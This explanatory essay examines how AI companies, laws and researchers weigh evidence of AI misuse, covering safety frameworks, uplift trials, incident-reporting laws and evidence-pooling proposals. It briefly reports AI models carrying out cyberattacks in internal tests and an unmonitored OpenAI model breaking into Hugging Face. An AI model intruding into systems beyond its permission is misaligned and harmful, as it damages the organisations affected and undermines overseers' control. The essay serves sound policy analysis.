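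People have almost certainly used AI in more plots than any list shows. The number of plots in which AI made a difference could be higher or lower than the number listed, and would stay uncertain even if every secret case became public.

The dates in these databases can also mislead. The AI Incident Database dates an entry by the event if that date is known, then by the first harm, and otherwise by a lawsuit or news report. An old event that was reported late can therefore be listed under the wrong year, which can distort trends over time.

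### What the lists are good for

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The cases collected so far show that terrorists have used chatbots for more than propaganda, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before. They didn't have to be a representative sample to show this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks as one purpose of incident reports, along with preventing repeats and checking whether safeguards work.

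For early warning, the details of a case matter more than the total number of cases. Broekaert and Webber noticed that plotters were making pictures of their planned attacks, which someone thinking only about bomb recipes might have missed. A company can look for that behaviour in its own logs, and people who write prompt tests can add questions about it. If the behaviour turns out to be rare, they will have wasted little effort.

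Investigators can also use the lists to find evidence. Each entry leads to a police force, a court or a company that may have the full conversation, the search history and the device. Aviation has official investigators who examine such material after a crash, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have nothing similar and rely mainly on the press. It cites critics who complain that press reports leave out what developers would need to avoid the same mistake. An investigator with access to the evidence could establish what each plotter in ICCT's twelve cases asked the AI, what he did with the answer, and what he had already found elsewhere, which would tell us more about uplift than adding another hundred entries.

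## How AI companies and governments use this evidence

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before the public has used it, so they can't wait for a police file or an incident database entry. The largest developers explain how they decide in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each company names the abilities it considers most dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model above the threshold needs. Lawmakers have started to base rules on these documents, and they also require companies to report some kinds of harm after release.

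### What triggers stricter safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets thresholds for four abilities. Two concern misuse, specifically chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic measures the higher threshold against a world whose best AI models are those of 2023, but gives no baseline for the lower one. The other two thresholds concern AI systems that sabotage important work and AI that automates research.

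None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about helping people carry out cyberattacks, although the company's logs are among the best evidence of such attacks. Another spying campaign like the one it reported in November 2025 would therefore not cross any threshold. Anthropic instead deals with hackers through its usage rules and by banning accounts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline is unusually clear. Because it predates ChatGPT and stays fixed when new models come out, small increases in assistance from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. A model can reach the higher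 "Critical" level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is close to the definition of uplift, the result with AI minus the result without it, but applied to victims instead of test scores. Additional expected harm is harder to estimate than a test score because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

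All three companies rely mainly on tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, containing its test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence. That evidence can include real-world misuse, but no amount of misuse automatically triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI calls experience with past models an important source of information about existing risks, and adds that some safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened. This is sensible for a man-made pandemic, because safeguards should be in place before one happens. Testimony, court files and incident lists therefore mostly influence which threats a company tests for and how it blocks them.

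AI companies seem to give more weight to incidents caused by their own models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents that included cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests. The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new precautions: one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke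 in because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

When a model misbehaves in a company's own test, the company has complete records of what it did. The company also can't argue that the culprit would have managed just as well with a search engine, because the culprit is the model itself. This may be why such incidents change decisions more readily than a terrorist's chat with a model does.

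### "Significant", without a number

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and companies often promised only to "consider" important steps such as pausing development.

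The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a proposal that borrows from nuclear power and aviation, written by SaferAI, where they did the work. They also graded what companies had promised, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% is out of date, but the finding about vague words still holds for the current texts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no figure for "meaningful" assistance. Anthropic gives numbers for automated research, where one test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, but none for "significantly help".

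Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' chance of completing a dangerous task from 5% to 9%. One employee could call this increase significant because the success rate nearly doubled, while another could call it insignificant because 91% of novices still fail. Both would be applying the policy correctly, so an employee who wants to release the model on schedule could defend the second reading as well as the first.

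Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its best tests change often, and a fixed test can miss a new danger or wrongly flag a harmless model. This is a fair argument against choosing one number for all future models, but a weaker one against publishing, after each decision, how large a gain the company would have considered too large. Amazon was able to set such a figure before its planning trial.

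The new policy is stricter on one point than the competitor clauses GovAI described. Anthropic has to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the Risk Report.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The measures came in levels, and a model needed Level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 3 required better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with such weapons.

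When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this. People using Opus 4 had done much better than the control group in Anthropic's planning trial, but a better plan does not prove that they could have made a weapon. Anthropic announced that it could not clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, although it had done so for every earlier model, and applied level 3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. It did rule out the danger for Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, which had given a smaller gain in the trial. The trial was only one of several tests, so these decisions do not show that the limit lay between the two gains.

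Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "has been shown". Suppose a company considers a danger shown when its probability is at least 95%, and ruled out when it is at most 5%. At 10%, 50% or 90%, the danger is neither shown nor ruled out. A company that acts only when the danger has been shown would do nothing in all three cases, while one that acts unless it can rule out the danger would add safeguards in all of them.

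The size of a trial also matters. For example, a threefold gain might be dangerous, and a small trial might find a twofold gain with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5. That trial doesn't show any gain, but it can't rule out a threefold one. A larger trial with the same result and an interval from 1.6 to 2.5 would rule it out. A company therefore has a reason to pay for good trials if it has to rule out danger, but to run small ones if it waits for proof of danger.

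The stricter safeguards are only weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, because Anthropic applied them when its tests had left that in doubt. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

The laboratory trial that summer found no clear gain for novices with AI, but this doesn't make either decision a mistake. Neither company could have known the result, and the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

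Critics can more reasonably object that precautions like these seldom end. Anthropic called level 3 provisional in 2025, and in its 2026 policy it promised to "maintain or improve" the same protections. Keeping them may well be right, since the models have become much more capable, but it means nobody ever had to settle whether Opus 4 needed level 3. Companies can also change what a level requires. Eight days before Opus 4's release, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It explained that criminals were more likely to get round the safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of stealing it.

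The standard may also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If companies can't rule out danger for any new model, the standard will no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

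### Acting at 10%

It can be right to act on a danger that probably isn't real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives dangerous uplift, and that if it does, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm. Stricter safeguards would prevent 80% of this and would cost $20 million, including the legitimate questions they block. The rule is to act if:

probability of danger × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

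Here the left side is 0.1 × $800 million, or $80 million, which is four times the cost. The company should add the safeguards even though it has a 90% chance of wasting the money. It should do so at any probability above 2.5%.

Whether the safeguards are worth their cost depends on what blocked attackers would do instead. If 70% of them would switch to a rival's model and do the same harm, the safeguards prevent only $240 million of harm, and the expected benefit falls to $24 million, barely more than the cost. If 90% would switch, the expected benefit falls to $8 million, less than the cost. But if every company reasons this way, none will add safeguards, and attackers will have several dangerous models to choose from. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says this is why its policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should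 do.

The main objection is that the rule can justify almost any restriction, even a government ban on chemistry textbooks. If the harm is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the same $20 million of safeguards are worth having at a probability of 1 in 400,000. No test can distinguish 1 in 400,000 from 1 in 40 million, so the decision depends on how bad a disaster someone can imagine.

The objection is strong when the only support for the probability is that nobody can prove it is zero. There is also a very small chance that a model might help scientists stop a pandemic, for example, and under the same rule the company would have to release it without restrictions. The objection is much weaker at 10%, if the 10% comes from trials and expert tests. The Opus 4 decision meets that condition fairly well. Anthropic had a worrying result from a trial, the filters covered a narrow set of topics,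 and people could still use the model for everything else. A date for reviewing the decision would have improved it.

Precautions can also be far more burdensome than a filter. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. A pause keeps the models from everyone who would have used them well, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of danger or a larger harm.

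### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

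The laws also require companies to report some incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Harm a company must report | Required link between model and harm | Deadline | Who receives and checks the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The model led to the harm "directly or indirectly" | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
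| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model | For catastrophes, the model "materially" contributed | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |

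The European code requires the weakest link between a model and a harm. A company that signs the code has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. An indirect contribution is enough, so a killing might be reportable if the killer acted on a chatbot's answer, even one he could have found quickly elsewhere.

California's definition of catastrophic risk comes closer to a test of uplift. It excludes information from a model if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. OpenAI's reply after the Las Vegas explosion, that ChatGPT had supplied only public information, would be a good defence under this rule. But the rule doesn't count the time a chatbot saves by finding and combining public facts, which was the main gain GAO claimed to have found.

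California's thresholds are also so high that hardly any known cases would qualify. The Florida State University shooting killed two people. The spying case Anthropic reported involved no known deaths and has no published estimate of damage. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but the law counts a theft only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and people had prepared that operation for months.

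The officials who receive these reports have different powers. The EU's AI Office can check a company's account by demanding documents and testing the model itself, and it can seek fines. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from companies, so it may learn of some incidents that companies don't report, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect chat logs. The office keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. None of the three laws lets independent researchers read the reports.

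A company also has to learn of the harm before it can report it. The company has the conversation, while the police know about the victim and have the suspect's phone, and often neither knows what the other has. The EU's code suggests that companies check police reports, news stories and incident databases. This should uncover more cases, but a report to the AI Office may then rest only on a newspaper article.

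### Official assessments and risk models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has more than 100 expert authors and the backing of over 30 countries. It came out in February 2026, before most of that year's cases. It treats it as established that criminals and state-linked hackers use AI, and that people use it for fraud and blackmail, but it finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Of the four claims, it treats use as proven and the amount of uplift as mostly unknown.

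Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out the possibility that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. These decisions provide no evidence about that risk beyond the companies' own tests.

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of computer intrusion more effective by 2027. British intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a probability of about 95% or more, so the forecast is more precise than any company's use of "significant". But the published version leaves out most of the evidence, so readers have to trust the agency's judgement.

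Risk modellers try to estimate harm numerically. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticise company frameworks for setting limits on what a model can do but not on the resulting risk. For each type of cyberattack, they estimate four quantities with and without AI: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

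Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in harm. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $1 million. The annual damage is $50 million. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to 15 and the success rate to 6%, the damage more than doubles to $108 million, though none of the three factors has risen by more than half. An uplift trial would have measured only the change in success rate from 5% to 6%.

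Murray and colleagues mostly use experts' estimates for these quantities, citing a "paucity of data" on harm that can be directly linked to AI. Aviation regulators can require that the worst failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, partly because they have decades of flights to learn from. Some large collections of AI cases do exist. A Google DeepMind team led by Mikel Rodriguez used more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks, but asked experts which steps were the most expensive.

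Old incident records don't help much in judging current models, because they mostly cover weaker ones. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of AI-assisted attack in four years, the record is still consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of up to 0.75 attacks a year (3 divided by the number of years). If only the last six months tell us about current models, that upper limit rises to 6 attacks a year. The relevant period starts over with each new generation of models, so the evidence goes out of date almost as fast as researchers collect it.

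Experts' estimates avoid this delay, but they may repeat what the experts have read in the news. Expert forecasters also overestimated the laboratory trial's results. One advantage of a numerical estimate is that it can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, the modellers have something to correct, whereas almost any outcome could be said to fit a prediction of "significantly" more damage.

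### Two proposals to pool evidence

Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, argues that the evidence exists but is scattered. AI companies see suspicious users, intelligence agencies have secret reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews. She told the Washington Examiner that the United States should have a "fusion center", where officials with security clearances and chosen company representatives could share information about threats. They would write joint risk assessments and run secret tests of models, under rules protecting classified intelligence and trade secrets. An essay in War on the Rocks also calls for new structures, on the grounds that private companies' dominance of advanced AI leaves a gap in knowledge of the threats.

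Pooling evidence would help most with telling whether two reports have the same origin, which outsiders can't do because they don't see all the sources. Suppose analysts start with a 20% probability that a group got uplift, then receive an interview with a likelihood ratio of 2, company logs with a ratio of 3 and an intelligence report with a ratio of 4. If the three are independent, the ratios multiply to 24 and the probability rises to 86%. If the intelligence report only repeats what the company told the agency, it adds no new evidence, so the combined ratio is 6 and the probability is 60%.

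But the centre's conclusions would mostly be secret, so the public would have to trust officials and companies that both have reasons to stress the threat. The centre would also be an American body, while many of the attacks happen elsewhere. Unless its rules prevented this, officials could use the centre to read chats that the police would otherwise need a court order to get.

In *Closing the Gap*, an article for GNET, Nathan Heath (2026), who runs an AI safety start-up, proposes a more open arrangement. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body founded by technology companies, would collect reports of terrorist misuse, check them and pass the results to its members. The forum already shares digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Under Heath's plan, it would also share information about ways of getting round safeguards and patterns that mark a suspicious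 user. Companies can use this information without names or conversations, so the plan needs less private data than Hersman's. It would probably miss the classified evidence.

Heath's main complaint is that none of the three companies' frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI mentions terrorists only as people who might use biological, chemical or similar weapons. The EU's code doesn't list terrorism separately either. This description is fair, but the omission is partly deliberate, because the frameworks cover catastrophes that kill thousands, and a car bomb doesn't do that. Companies deal with ordinary terrorism through their usage rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tested recent models for help with extremism, as Heath acknowledges.

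The limit on size still leaves a gap, because small attacks add up. If terrorists killed 7,000 people a year and AI raised this by 10%, another 700 people would die each year, though no single attack would come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could close the gap by setting a threshold for total expected deaths. Heath weakens his case by relying on the claim that AI gives terrorists "dangerous uplift", which Juelich's interviews can't establish. But a company can test for uplift without first proving it exists, and Heath mostly asks for testing.

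Heath also has interests of his own. He is a paid tester for OpenAI and Anthropic, and his start-up turns test results into governance advice. GNET is the research arm of the forum he wants to give the new job to.

### Who should be able to read the logs

An outside review has already shown that a company can share confidential evidence with a reviewer without making all of it public. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential details from the review, but METR could disclose that details had been removed and whether any conclusion depended on them. After reviewing this material, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about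 the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

METR was looking at automated research. An outside review of misuse would be harder because reviewers would have to read other people's conversations, which can include illnesses, affairs, business plans and, in hacking cases, victims' passwords. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the automated research threshold and has important passages removed, or when the trust asks for one.

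The simplest option would be to let reviewers read the logs of accounts the company has already banned. These users have the weakest claim to privacy, though some banned accounts will belong to people whose keys were stolen. Reviewers could use the logs to check the company's description of a particular case, but they couldn't learn how many dangerous users the company had missed.

To estimate how many dangerous users a company misses, reviewers could be allowed to write their own search program and run it on the company's computers. This would work better than reading random conversations. If 1 account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, a reviewer who read 10,000 random accounts would have about a 90% chance of finding none, after intruding on 10,000 people. Suppose instead that the reviewers search 100 million accounts, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the program finds 800 of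 these along with 10,000 harmless ones. If they read 500 of the accounts it finds, about 37 will be dangerous. They can then check how many of the 37 the company had already caught. If it had caught 20, it is probably missing almost half of the dangerous users that such a search can find. It may be missing a larger share of the others, because users the reviewers' program can't find are likely to be hard for the company to find too.
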